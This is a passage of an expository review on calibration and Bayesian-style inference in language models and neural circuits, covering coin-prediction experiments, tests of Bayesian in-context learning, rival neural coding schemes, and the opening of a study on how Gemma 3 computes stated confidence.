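Calibration requires that no remapping of the predictor's outputs would lower its expected loss. Suppose a model gives some of its answers a probability of 0.8, and 60% of them are right. Changing every 0.8 to 0.6 would cut the average loss on those answers from 1.12 bits to 0.97. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no remapping lowers its expected loss. They also prove that a predictor is close to calibrated if gradual remappings can lower its loss only slightly.

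Logistic regression can't perform the remapping needed to calibrate its output. A deep network often could, with a few extra layers. If training continues until no easy improvement remains, the network should end up nearly calibrated, even if its predictions are far from the truth. Błasiok and colleagues present this last step as a heuristic, because nobody has proved that ordinary training finds all the easy improvements. The improvements also have to carry over to new data. An earlier generation of image classifiers fitted small training sets so closely that their training loss was a poor guide to their loss on new images, and they were poorly calibrated.

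This condition applies only to outputs. It doesn't require a network to have an internal state that stands for its uncertainty.

### Calibration over meanings

Users care about a model's answers, but log loss is computed on tokens, and the training objective doesn't include the total probability of all the ways of saying "Canberra". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found that this total is nevertheless often calibrated in base models, which have learned only to predict text. They sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations, using models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and four sets of trivia and mathematics questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a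 full sentence. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

Their explanation extends the remapping argument. If a model puts 80% of its probability on Canberra in cases where it is right 60% of the time, it could lower its loss by making every string that means Canberra less likely. However, it has to do this one token at a time, starting before the answer is complete. Suppose it would begin with one of three tokens:

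| First token | Probability | Chance that the finished answer means Canberra | Probability after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.4 | 1 | 0.3 |
| "It" | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| "Sydney" | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

The correction multiplies the probability of every Canberra string by 0.375 and rescales the total to 1. "It" stays at 0.5 because answers that start with "It" usually name Canberra but sometimes name Sydney, and the probability lost by the Canberra answers equals the probability gained by the Sydney ones. To make the correction, the model needs the chances in the third column, which the first-token probabilities don't contain. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit could make such corrections if it had these chances as inputs. They conjecture that base models will be calibrated over meanings when they can easily predict, from the question alone, how their own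 answers will be distributed.

To test this, they added a small set of weights to Qwen2.5 base models and trained those weights to output this distribution immediately. On school arithmetic problems, the models that learned this more easily were also better calibrated. The result supports the conjecture, but as with a probe, the added weights may calculate something that the original model never did.

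The argument depends on a proper loss, but later training often uses other objectives. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example responses, again with log loss, and a version that was also trained with direct preference optimisation to favour the responses people prefer. The third version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Across their wider set of chat models, the typical error was overconfidence.

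Reasoning step by step also disturbed calibration in mathematics, even in base models, which became underconfident. On the school arithmetic problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often appeared in only a modest share of the 50 samples. A model that works through a problem usually can't predict its final answer before it starts, so the explanation for calibration no longer applies. Chat assistants that reason before they answer differ in both respects from base models that answer directly, so good calibration in those base models is little evidence that the assistants are well calibrated.

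### What a coin predictor needs

Calibration limits what a network may output. A sequence of predictions also reveals what information the network needs along the way. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. After k heads in n flips, Bayes' rule gives each bias θ a weight proportional to θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Averaging over these weights gives the probability that the next flip is heads:

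P(heads) = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

After 1 head in 2 flips, the predicted probability of heads is 2/4, and after 50 heads in 100 flips it is 51/102, so both predictions are 0.5. If the next flip is heads, they become 3/5 = 0.60 and 52/103 = 0.505. The prediction moves further after the short record because the coin's bias is more uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 0.22 compared with 0.05 after the long record. A good predictor therefore needs the number of flips as well as its current estimate. Treating the long record like the short one and predicting 0.60 would add only about 0.027 bits to the expected loss on the next flip, so training penalizes this mistake weakly.

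The requirement also depends on which coins the predictor might meet. Suppose that every coin has a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal chances. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four, so only the difference between heads and tails matters:

| Record | Prediction now, either prior | After one more head, any bias possible | After one more head, bias 0.2 or 0.8 |
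|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head in 2 flips | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 50 heads in 100 flips | 0.50 | 0.505 | 0.68 |

With these coins, the current estimate is enough and the predictor can ignore the number of flips.

In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained one small transformer on each kind of coin. Both closely matched the ideal predictions at every bias and sequence length tested. On sequences from coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, the transformer trained on just those two biases had a total loss 2.293 bits lower over 256 predictions than the other transformer. The difference between the two ideal predictors was 2.290 bits.

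A recurrent network that reads one flip at a time stores information about past flips only in its internal state, so that state must differ after 1 head in 2 flips and after 50 heads in 100. If the states were the same, the network would make the same prediction after another head, when it should predict 0.60 in the first case and 0.505 in the second. The state doesn't have to contain anything that looks like a count.

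A transformer can reread all the earlier flips at each position. To explain their results, Feder and Urbanke propose that attention collects the earlier heads and tails and a feed-forward block turns the result into a prediction. To predict 0.505, the network can work out 52/103 from the whole record without having stored its previous estimate or the uncertainty around it. The task requires the relevant information to be available when the network makes its prediction, but doesn't require the network to store it from one flip to the next. Experiments suggest that some transformers do hold such belief states in their residual streams, but this doesn't follow from the task.

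### From Bayesian behaviour to computing with probabilities

The coin rule follows from Bayes' theorem, yet using it takes no probability theory. A program that adds one to the number of heads, adds two to the number of flips and divides will match the ideal predictor on every sequence. Even so, it is tempting to argue as follows:

1. The best solution to a task uses a prior, a likelihood and Bayes' rule.
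2. A network's behaviour closely matches that solution.
3. So the network represents probabilities and combines them by Bayes' rule.

The conclusion also requires that no simpler procedure would produce the same behaviour. Psychologists had the same dispute about people. In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), Matt Jones and Bradley Love objected to research that explained behaviour only by working out the optimal response to the environment. They compared this research to behaviourism because it left out mental representations and processes, and they wanted Bayesian models to make experimentally testable claims about mechanisms.

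In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis (2012) also criticised the second step. They argued that researchers who can choose the prior and the likelihood after seeing the data can make many kinds of behaviour look optimal, and that non-Bayesian rules often fit the same data equally well. Ku and colleagues defend a more modest use of Bayesian models. They argue that even if a system only roughly approximates Bayesian inference, researchers can use its departures from the ideal to identify behaviour that needs an explanation at another level.

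*Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback* (Orhan and Ma, 2017) provides a good test of the argument because its networks were never trained on anything explicitly probabilistic. They received noisy signals from simulated sensory neurons, and the feedback after each trial was only the true value or the correct category. In one of nine tasks, a network had to estimate a location from two cues whose reliability varied from trial to trial, so the best estimate gave more weight to the more reliable cue. The trained networks came close to ideal performance across the tasks, and a comparison model that ignored differences in reliability did much worse on most of them.

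The networks also generalised beyond their training conditions. Orhan and Ma trained one network on just 50 examples, in which the two cues were always equally reliable. When they then made one cue up to five times stronger than the other, the network correctly shifted weight toward the stronger cue. Its error was 10.9% above the ideal.

This looks like computing with probabilities, but the simulated neurons had already done much of the work. They fired more when a cue was more reliable. Suppose the first cue produces 30 spikes centred on 10° and the second produces 10 spikes centred on 14°. Pooling all the spikes and taking their average location gives

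(30 × 10 + 10 × 14) / 40 = 11°

The first cue gets three times the weight of the second without a separate step to estimate reliability. Orhan and Ma give an ideal rule of this form, which is accurate when the signals are strong, as they were in that test. They attribute the generalisation partly to the rule, which gives the same answer when both cues become stronger by the same factor, and partly to how the network tends to behave outside its training conditions.

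Orhan and Ma tested whether a trained two-cue network kept information about uncertainty as well as its estimate. They froze the weights of its hidden layer and connected the layer to a larger network that also received a third cue. Suppose the first two cues produce 40 spikes in total and point to 11°, while the third produces 20 spikes centred on 17°. The best overall estimate is then (40 × 11 + 20 × 17) / 60 = 13°. The 11° estimate alone isn't enough to calculate this, because its weight depends on the number of spikes. The larger network learned to combine all three cues almost perfectly, so the frozen layer had preserved most of the information about uncertainty.

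However, the first network did not need that information to produce its estimate, and the layers that later used it were new. The experiment therefore resembles a successful probe. Orhan and Ma expect such information to survive in many networks, since even a few random combinations of the inputs can preserve much of their information.

Orhan and Ma's recurrent network is stronger evidence that a network uses information about uncertainty. It tracked a moving stimulus through a series of signals whose reliability changed at every step. To weigh each new signal correctly, it had to keep track of how uncertain its last estimate was, for the same reason that a recurrent coin predictor must keep track of the number of flips. Its near-ideal tracking therefore implies that its state held that information and that the information affected later estimates. The tracking doesn't show what form the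 information took, and in their feedforward networks the form differed between tasks.

They also showed that behaviour can approach the ideal through cruder rules. They gave networks the same sequence of trials that a monkey had received in a categorisation task. Early in training, a rule in which the category boundary depended on the square of the noise best described the monkey's choices. Later, a rule in which it depended linearly on the noise fitted better. The networks changed in the same way. Both rules take the noise into account, but neither is optimal. Human participants learned faster than the networks, perhaps because the experimenters had told them about the task and shown them examples.

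### Tests of Bayesian in-context learning

Researchers call it in-context learning when a language model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Several papers have proposed that this is approximately Bayesian inference, where the examples are the data and the prior comes from the model's training.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested a consequence of that proposal. If the order of the data is irrelevant, a Bayesian's current prediction must equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after seeing more data. In the coin example, a Bayesian that has seen one head in two flips predicts heads with probability 0.5. The next flip will move the prediction to 0.6 or 0.4 with equal probability, so the average is still 0.5. The same should hold if the model generates the next flips itself,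 because they add no information about the coin.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found violations of this rule in some settings. The models followed the rule on short continuations but drifted from it on longer ones. Their uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning predicts. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

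That conclusion holds for a Bayesian who assumes the order doesn't matter. Order matters in most text, so a language model may have learned to expect that it does. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave open models sequences of 100 flips in which the chance of heads changed from 75% to 25% halfway through. They compared the models' predictions with a formula that multiplies the accumulated counts of heads and tails by a factor γ before adding each new flip. When γ is 1, every flip counts equally, as it should for a coin with a fixed bias. A smaller γ gives older flips less weight.

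The best-fitting values of γ were all below 1. The discount has large effects, although Gupta and colleagues describe it as slight. In the long run, the formula's prediction reflects the equivalent of only about 1/(1 − γ) flips. That is roughly eight flips for Llama-3.1-8B (γ = 0.88) and two for the version trained to follow instructions (γ = 0.47). After 50 heads in 100 evenly mixed flips, one more head would move the prediction from 0.5 to about 0.56 for the first model and 0.77 for the second, compared with an ideal prediction of 0.505 for a fixed coin. After the first few flips, computing a formula like this no longer requires the number of flips, because each new flip has the same weight however many came before.

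The formula would still pass the averaging test because, for the first model, the next flip moves the prediction from 0.5 to either 0.56 or 0.44, which average to 0.5. A model can therefore satisfy the rule Falck and colleagues used while ignoring nearly all of a long record.

Gupta and colleagues found that every model they tested favoured heads before seeing any flips. Telling the base models the coin's bias had little effect, while showing them flips had much more. The researchers attribute most of the models' errors to poor priors rather than faulty updating, and they explicitly don't claim that the models are Bayesian internally. Bowers and Davis's objection applies because Gupta and colleagues fitted a separate γ to each model after seeing its predictions. A prior under which the coin is likely to change might justify some discounting, but the experiment doesn't establish that the models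 have one.

Order effects can also be a matter of degree. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) measure how far a model departs from a Bayesian predictor by its extra log loss. They find that the model's predictions are closer to the Bayesian ones than to the simple proportions in the data, especially when there are few examples. After two heads in two flips, for instance, the proportion of heads is 1, while the Bayesian rule for a coin of unknown bias gives heads a probability of 0.75.

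Small transformers trained on known sources of data allow stricter tests, because researchers can fix the prior in advance. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) reports that such transformers matched exact posteriors to within 0.001 bits on problems where memorising the answers was impossible. Networks of similar capacity without attention did far worse. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?* (Reuter, Rudner and colleagues, 2025), transformers had to output samples from the posterior itself, and the samples were about as good as those from standard statistical methods. These results show that transformers can learn to behave in a Bayesian way and, in the second case, to produce a posterior on demand, but a language model trained on ordinary text may do neither.

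Feder and Urbanke also predicted how their transformers would fail. In one test, each symbol encoded two values that changed independently, each by its own set of rules. The rules stayed fixed throughout every training sequence, but the experimenters replaced them partway through the test sequence. A Bayesian predictor that had learned that rules never change would adapt slowly, because it would keep counting outdated evidence. The transformers adapted just as slowly. Late in the sequence, replacing both sets of rules still added 0.350 bits to the loss per prediction, compared with a calculated 0.345.

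In another test, the transformers had to predict what would follow a symbol that had just appeared for the first time. Those trained on sequences in which all symbols tended to have the same successors based their predictions on what had followed other symbols. Those trained on sequences without this tendency made almost uniform predictions, as they should.

The researchers calculated the expected results from the training distribution alone, so the usual objection about convenient priors is weak here. But the success still concerns only the network's behaviour. Feder and Urbanke write, "Agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation." A network could keep running totals and convert them into predictions with a learned formula, much as the coin program does.

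### Incoherent probability judgements

Another way to compare a model with probability theory is to ask it for probabilities and check whether they are consistent. The probability that something happens and the probability that it doesn't should add up to 1. For any two events A and B, the following sum should be zero:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

Ku and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths in which GPT-4's answers systematically broke such rules, in ways that resembled human errors. Its answers also varied when Zhu and Griffiths repeated a question, and varied most for events it rated neither very likely nor very unlikely.

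This pattern is weak evidence that the algorithm uses sampling. If each judgement were the share of favourable cases in a small random sample of size n, its variance would be p(1 − p)/n, which is greatest at p = 0.5. But other kinds of noise would produce a similar pattern, because estimates near 0 or 1 have less room to vary.

A model may have coherent probabilities even if its answers are incoherent. Ku and colleagues point out that performance can depend on how a researcher asks the question. In gambling experiments, for example, language models made almost perfectly rational choices when they reasoned step by step. Without that reasoning, their choices were noisy and sometimes ignored the probabilities. A model could also assign well-calibrated token probabilities to its answers and still report a 40% chance of rain and a 70% chance of no rain.

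## Different encodings of the same probability distribution

Suppose a network has to judge the tilt of a striped pattern from noisy signals. A computational-level description uses Bayes' rule to specify which posterior the network should reach, but not how activity represents that posterior or which operations update it. Neuroscientists have proposed several answers, each of which leads to a different algorithm for the same problem. *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* (Haefner, Savin and colleagues, 2024), written jointly by supporters of the rival schemes, sets out three of them in a common notation.

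### Probabilistic population codes

In 2006, Wei Ji Ma, Jeffrey Beck, Peter Latham and Alexandre Pouget proposed probabilistic population codes, in which the logarithm of a probability distribution is a weighted sum of neurons' activity. The same visual pattern evokes a different response each time an animal sees it, so any one response could have come from several patterns. In this theory, Bayes' rule converts that ambiguity into a probability distribution over patterns, as *The Redemption of Noise* (Echeveste and Lengyel, 2018) explains.

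In the simplest case, the neurons fire independently and their spike counts follow Poisson distributions. A neuron that fires f spikes on average then fires exactly n with probability fⁿ exp(−f) / n!. Let fᵢ(s) be the average count of neuron i when the tilt is s, and rᵢ its actual count. Multiplying the probabilities across neurons and taking logs gives

log P(r | s) = Σ rᵢ log fᵢ(s) − Σ fᵢ(s) − Σ log rᵢ!

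The last term doesn't depend on the tilt. The middle term doesn't either, if the neurons' preferred tilts are so evenly and closely spaced that every tilt produces the same total number of spikes on average. With a flat prior, the log posterior is therefore

log P(s | r) = Σ rᵢ log fᵢ(s) + constant

This is linear in the spike counts, since every spike from neuron i adds the same curve, log fᵢ(s). Now suppose that each tuning curve is a Gaussian of width σ around the neuron's preferred tilt sᵢ, with a peak of g spikes. Then

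log P(s | r) = −Σ rᵢ (s − sᵢ)² / (2σ²) + constant

The posterior is also Gaussian. Its mean is the average of the neurons' preferred tilts, weighted by their spike counts, and its variance is σ² divided by the total number of spikes. With a tuning width σ of 10°, 25 spikes give a standard deviation of 2° and 100 spikes give 1°. The peak g is absorbed into the constant. If low contrast makes every neuron fire less, the posterior widens by the right amount, and later stages don't need a separate measure of contrast.

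Combining two independent cues means multiplying their likelihoods, or equivalently adding their log likelihoods. Here a network can do that by adding the two cues' spikes, neuron by neuron. If one cue produces 25 spikes centred on 40° and another produces 75 centred on 44°, the sum is 100 spikes centred on 43°, and the combined likelihood has a standard deviation of 1°. This is why pooling spikes worked for Orhan and Ma's two-cue network. A Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 2° would act like another 25 spikes centred on its mean.

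The neurons don't have to be independent or exactly Poisson. According to Echeveste and Lengyel, a later stage can ignore contrast and similar factors if tuning curves have the same shape for every preferred tilt and these factors don't change each neuron's Fano factor (the variance of its spike count divided by the mean). In real neurons, the Fano factor changes with contrast and when a stimulus appears. Experiments have still confirmed that weighted sums of activity in the visual cortex can recover the likelihood, but they varied at most one such factor at a time.

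### Distributed distributional codes

Some problems require adding probabilities instead of multiplying them, for instance when a network has to average over an unknown distance to judge an object's size. Population codes make this hard because the log of a sum is not the sum of the logs. A distributed distributional code makes it easy. It sets each neuron's firing rate to the average value of that neuron's tuning function φᵢ over the posterior:

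rateᵢ = Σ φᵢ(z) P(z | observation), where the sum runs over the possible values of z

If a quantity x has a Gaussian posterior with mean 3 and standard deviation 2, two neurons with the tuning functions x and x² would have rates of 3 and 13, in arbitrary units. A later stage could compute the expected value of x² − 2x as a weighted sum of these rates, 13 − 2 × 3 = 7, without reconstructing the distribution. A population code would instead represent the posterior by its mean divided by its variance, 0.75, and one divided by its variance, 0.25.

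If the prior is flat and a second, independent cue leads to the same posterior on its own, the population code adds the two pairs to get 1.5 and 0.5, which correctly imply a mean of 3 and a variance of 2. The rates of the distributed distributional code have to change from 3 and 13 to 3 and 11, and adding the old rates would not produce this. The distributed distributional code does better when the network has to average over two equally likely cases with means of 3 and 7 and variances of 4. The second case has rates of 7 and 53, so averaging the rates gives 5 and 33, which correctly implies a variance of 33 − 5² = 8. Averaging the population code's numbers would wrongly give a variance of 4.

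For a Gaussian, both pairs of numbers contain the same information. Haefner and colleagues show that the two codes can be converted into each other for a much wider family of distributions, though the conversion may take a lot of computation. Many inference algorithms alternate between the two codes, so a brain might use different codes in different areas.

### Sampling codes

In a sampling code, activity at any moment represents a single possibility drawn at random from the posterior. *The Hamiltonian Brain* (Aitchison and Lengyel, 2016) gives the example of an animal rustling in the dark. If the chance that it is dangerous is 20%, a system that considers only the most likely explanation will treat it as harmless. In a sampling code, activity would represent "dangerous" about a fifth of the time, and a later stage could use that proportion to decide whether to run.

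Sampling takes time. If independent draws come every 20 milliseconds, half a second provides 25 of them, and the observed proportion has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 25) = 0.08. Speed also depends on the method. In Langevin sampling, activity drifts towards more probable interpretations while noise perturbs it. Hamiltonian sampling also gives the activity momentum, so it overshoots the most probable interpretation and explores more of the distribution. Aitchison and Lengyel found that their Hamiltonian network was about ten times as efficient as a Langevin version with the same posterior and noise. Knowing that a network uses a sampling code is therefore not enough to identify its algorithm.

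| | Probabilistic population code | Distributed distributional code | Sampling code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What activity represents | Terms of the log posterior | Averages over the posterior | One draw from the posterior |
| Effect of greater uncertainty about tilt | Fewer spikes | More neurons active | More variation over time |
| Combining independent cues | Add activity | Multiply rates and rescale | Add the inputs that steer the sampling |
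| Averaging over an unknown variable | Non-linear operations | Weighted sum | Read only the neurons for the other variables |

### Variability in the visual cortex

The clearest prediction of sampling codes concerns variability. Orbán, Berkes and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex*, tested it with a model of the primary visual cortex, V1. The model treats a small patch of an image as

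image = contrast × Σ (intensityᵢ × featureᵢ) + noise

where the features are edges at different positions and angles. Each neuron's membrane potential represents a draw of one feature's intensity.

The simplest case has one feature, a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.1 and a known contrast c. The posterior variance is then 1 / (1 + c²/0.1), which is 1 for a blank image, 0.29 at a contrast of 0.5 and 0.09 at a contrast of 1. Neurons should therefore vary less from moment to moment when contrast is high. Changing the image at a fixed contrast should alter the average response but not its variability, because the image doesn't appear in the formula. In the full model, however, rotating a grating does change variability slightly.

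Orbán and colleagues set most of the model's parameters from the statistics of natural images. Four other parameters linked feature intensities to neural activity. The researchers took one from earlier literature, tuned the other three to recordings, and used the same values in every simulation. The model's predictions matched data from two species. In anaesthetised cats, membrane potentials varied less at high contrast, whether or not the grating had the neuron's preferred orientation. In awake macaques, the Fano factor was lower at high contrast even after the researchers matched average firing rates (800 values per condition, p < 0.0001).

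These findings are hard to reconcile with the version of the population code that needs constant Fano factors, but Haefner and colleagues argue that other versions are compatible with them. Variability can also arise under any scheme if the posterior changes between trials, for instance because the eyes move slightly.

Spontaneous activity is better evidence for sampling. An animal in complete darkness has no visual evidence, so its posterior should equal its prior. If its internal model is well calibrated, the average posterior over natural scenes should equal the prior too. A sampling code therefore predicts that activity in the dark has the same distribution as activity pooled over natural scenes. In 2011, Pietro Berkes and colleagues found this match in mature ferrets. A distributed distributional code predicts that the average rates match, but not necessarily the whole distributions,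 and a population code predicts no particular relation. Haefner and colleagues conclude that every scheme can roughly explain the data they review, with this match as the possible exception. The argument for sampling assumes that the visual system treats darkness as an absence of information.

### Paths in the hippocampus

Direct comparisons of the schemes on the same recordings are rare. *Sampling motion trajectories during hippocampal theta sequences* (Ujfalussy and Orbán, 2022) compares them using existing data from four rats that searched for food in an arena two metres square. Each of the eight sessions included 68 to 242 excitatory cells from the hippocampus, many of which fired mainly when the rat was in a particular place. These cells fire in a sequence during each cycle of a brain rhythm called theta, six to ten times a second, and the sequence traces a path from just behind the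 animal to a little way ahead.

The rat knows less about where it will be than about where it has been, so its uncertainty should grow within each cycle. Ujfalussy and Orbán could therefore study uncertainty without changing the stimulus. With a population code, the cells should fire less as uncertainty grows. A distributed distributional code should spread activity over more cells, and a sampling code should make the late parts of the paths differ more from cycle to cycle. The researchers also considered a fourth scheme, in which the cells encode only the most likely path, not the uncertainty.

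They first simulated 200 cells under each scheme. All four simulations reproduced the known features of hippocampal activity, including the sequences, so those features couldn't distinguish the schemes. Using more specific measures, they found no evidence in the real recordings for either scheme that encodes a whole distribution at once. The paths varied between cycles as they would under sampling, and successive paths tended to deviate in opposite directions, which is a sign of efficient sampling because it spreads out the samples.

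The theoretical minimum error in decoding the rat's position from 20 milliseconds of activity was 16 to 30 centimetres, while a typical path was only about 20 centimetres long, so the analysis had to average over thousands of cycles. The comparison assumes that the cells represent beliefs about location. Haefner and colleagues point to evidence that the cells represent something more general, in which case the schemes might make different predictions.

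### One population with two codes

A choice of variable can do more than change the predictions. Shivkumar, Lange and colleagues (2018), in *A probabilistic population code based on neural samples*, prove that one set of neurons can use a sampling code for one variable and form a population code for another. They use a model of V1 like the one above, without the contrast term:

1. The brain's internal model treats an image as a sum of features plus noise. At each moment, the neurons' activity is a draw from the posterior over the features' intensities, so this is a sampling code for intensities.
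2. An experimenter shows gratings that differ only in orientation, s. Each image is a template T(s) plus pixel noise with variance σ².
3. Averaging the neurons' activity over many draws gives a list of rates, x̄. Adding up the features in those proportions gives a reconstructed image, Ax̄, where the columns of A are the features.
4. An observer who knows the experiment can infer the orientation by comparing this reconstruction with each template. As the number of draws grows, the log posterior approaches −|T(s) − Ax̄|² / (2σ²) + log P(s) + constant.
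5. Expanding the square leaves only one term that involves both the orientation and the activity, T(s)·Ax̄ / σ². This is a weighted sum of the firing rates, with weights that depend on the orientation, so the rates form a population code for orientation.

For example, in a two-pixel image with one feature per pixel, a vertical pattern lights the first pixel and a horizontal one lights the second, so the templates are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If σ² is 0.5, and the first neuron is active in 80% of the draws and the second in 30%, the weighted sums are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for vertical and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for horizontal. If both orientations were equally likely beforehand, the log odds are 1, which gives vertical a probability of 0.73. The first neuron's rate of 0.8 is the probability, in the internal model, that the first feature is present, and it also adds to the log probability that the pattern is vertical.

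Uncertainty about the first feature appears in that neuron's variability, with a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, while uncertainty about orientation depends on the average rates and on σ². If the same rates occurred in an experiment where σ² was 1, the log odds would be 0.5 and the probability of vertical would be 0.62. Shivkumar and colleagues point out that experimenters who make a grating's orientation less certain by adding noise shouldn't necessarily expect neurons to vary more.

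The equivalence is exact only with infinitely many samples. With only a few, the distribution an observer decodes is wide and changes from one run to the next. The model is also too simple to describe real V1, and its population code needs to be adjusted for contrast, unlike that of Ma and colleagues. The proof shows that the two descriptions are compatible, which many researchers had doubted, but it does not show whether both are true of any real brain area.

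### Bayesian encoding and Bayesian decoding

*Bayesian Encoding and Decoding as Distinct Perspectives on Neural Coding* (Lange, Shivkumar and colleagues, 2023) traces part of the dispute to two different questions. Bayesian decoding concerns how a circuit could recover facts about the world from sensory activity, such as the orientation an experimenter chose. Bayesian encoding concerns how a circuit could carry out inference about the variables in its own internal model. Researchers usually define population codes by what an observer can decode, and the other two schemes by what the neurons encode.

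The difference can determine whether a result fits a sampling model or contradicts it. When contrast rises, the tuning curves of V1 neurons grow taller without becoming narrower. This is roughly what the model predicts if V1 samples the intensities of features. The same result seems to refute sampling if V1 is assumed to sample orientations, because greater certainty should then make the curves narrower.

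We therefore can't say whether V1 is a sampling code or a population code without specifying the variable and the timescale. The draws are visible only over short periods, whereas the population code appears in averages over longer ones. Two researchers who agree on the variable and the timescale can still disagree about the algorithm, and what later stages do with the activity is relevant to that disagreement. An observer can decode countless variables from the same rates by changing the weights, with one set for gratings and another for rotated pictures of houses. A brain area that needed the orientation would have to learn the right weights for each task. If no later stage computes the weighted sum for orientation, an experimenter can still decode the population code, but it fails the criterion of use.

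A standard linear probe for correctness models the log odds of a right answer as a weighted sum of the activations, just as a population code does for tilt. The researcher chooses the variable and fits the weights, so using the probe is Bayesian decoding.

Artificial networks can also use different codes at different stages, in which case they have no single code even for a given variable. *Dynamical Mechanism of Sampling-based Stochastic Inference under Probabilistic Population Codes* (2021) describes networks that learned to take a population code as input and produce samples from the posterior as output.

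### Experiments that could separate the schemes

Researchers disagree about whether sensory neurons encode only the likelihood or the full posterior, which includes the prior. Kuo and Walker (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework For Optimizing Experimental Design To Distinguish Probabilistic Neural Codes*, propose testing this by showing the same stimuli in two contexts with different priors. Neurons that encode the likelihood should respond to a given stimulus the same way in both contexts, while neurons that encode the posterior should respond differently.

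To measure the difference, they train two decoders on the responses. One estimates the likelihood, which the researchers then combine with the prior for the current context. The other estimates the posterior from the responses alone. Suppose a pattern tilts left 80% of the time in context A and 20% of the time in context B, the contexts are equally common, and the image is too faint to provide any evidence. If the neurons encode only the likelihood, their responses don't reveal the context, so the second decoder can do no better than give "left" a probability of 0.5. The correct value is 0.8 or 0.2, depending on the context, so the decoder loses about 0.28 bits per trial.

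Very different priors would make this effect larger but leave few stimuli that occur in both contexts. For low-contrast gratings, Kuo and Walker calculate that a good compromise is a pair of Gaussian priors about 30° apart, each with a standard deviation of about 20°. Even with these priors, the effect would be up to ten times smaller if the neurons encoded the posterior, so posterior coding is harder to confirm.

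Most existing recordings can't show whether neurons encode the likelihood or the posterior, because they use a single prior. Kuo and Walker analysed 169 sessions from the Allen Brain Observatory, in which all orientations were equally likely, and the two decoders did equally well (a difference in loss of 0.0024 ± 0.064). Their theory predicts this, since with a flat prior the posterior has the same shape as the likelihood. Their proposed experiment might not distinguish sampling codes from population codes either, because neurons that sampled image features under a fixed prior, as in the proof by Shivkumar and colleagues, would respond identically to a given grating in both contexts.

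Haefner and colleagues describe a test that researchers can use without knowing which variable the neurons represent. Suppose the posterior for one stimulus is an equal mixture of the posteriors for two others. In a distributed distributional code, and in a sampling code after averaging over time, the response to the first stimulus should lie halfway between the responses to the other two. In a population code it generally shouldn't, because log odds don't average the way probabilities do. For example, if the two posteriors give an event probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, the mixture gives it 0.7. The log odds for the two posteriors are 0 and 2.20, with a midpoint of 1.10, but the log odds for the mixture are 0.85.

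They also suggest switching off one brain area and recording from another that represents a related variable. In a sampling code, silence would mean certainty that the first area's variable is zero, so activity in the second area should become less variable. In a population code, silence would mean a lack of evidence, so the second area would represent its variable with less certainty, and its average activity should fall.

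Ablation in an artificial network raises the same problem, because the effect of setting an activation to zero depends on the code. In the population code, setting both 0.75 and 0.25 to zero gives a flat distribution, which represents complete ignorance about x. In the distributed distributional code, setting both rates, 3 and 13, to zero represents certainty that x is 0. Setting only the 13 to zero implies a variance of −9, which is impossible.

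## How a language model arrives at a stated confidence

When a user asks a language model how sure it is of an answer, it might reply "Highly likely" or "80". The model generates that reply like any other text, and several procedures could lead to it. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which one Gemma 3 27B uses. Google publishes its weights, so researchers can read and change its activations. The team works at Google DeepMind, which develops the model.

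### Two pairs of rival procedures

Suppose the model has answered "Canberra" and is then prompted for its confidence. It could work out a rating at that point from the question and answer. Or it could have rated the answer as soon as it was complete, stored the rating in the residual stream and retrieved it when prompted. Kumaran and colleagues call the first process just-in-time computation and the second cached retrieval.

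Experiments can separate the two because the model's computation at each position can depend only on the text up to that position. The main prompt gives a question and the model's own answer, starts a new line, and then asks for one of ten ratings, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). The pre-answer position is the colon before the answer, the post-answer position is the line break after it, and the report position is the final colon, where the model produces its rating. The request for a rating comes after the post-answer position, so it cannot affect what the model computes there.

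| Intervention | If the model computes confidence on request | If it stores confidence with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Steer the post-answer position | No effect on the rating | Rating moves, with the largest effect in earlier layers than at the report position |
| Stop the report position from reading the question and answer | Large effect | Little effect |
| Stop the report position from reading the post-answer position | Little effect | Large effect, unless other positions relay the signal |

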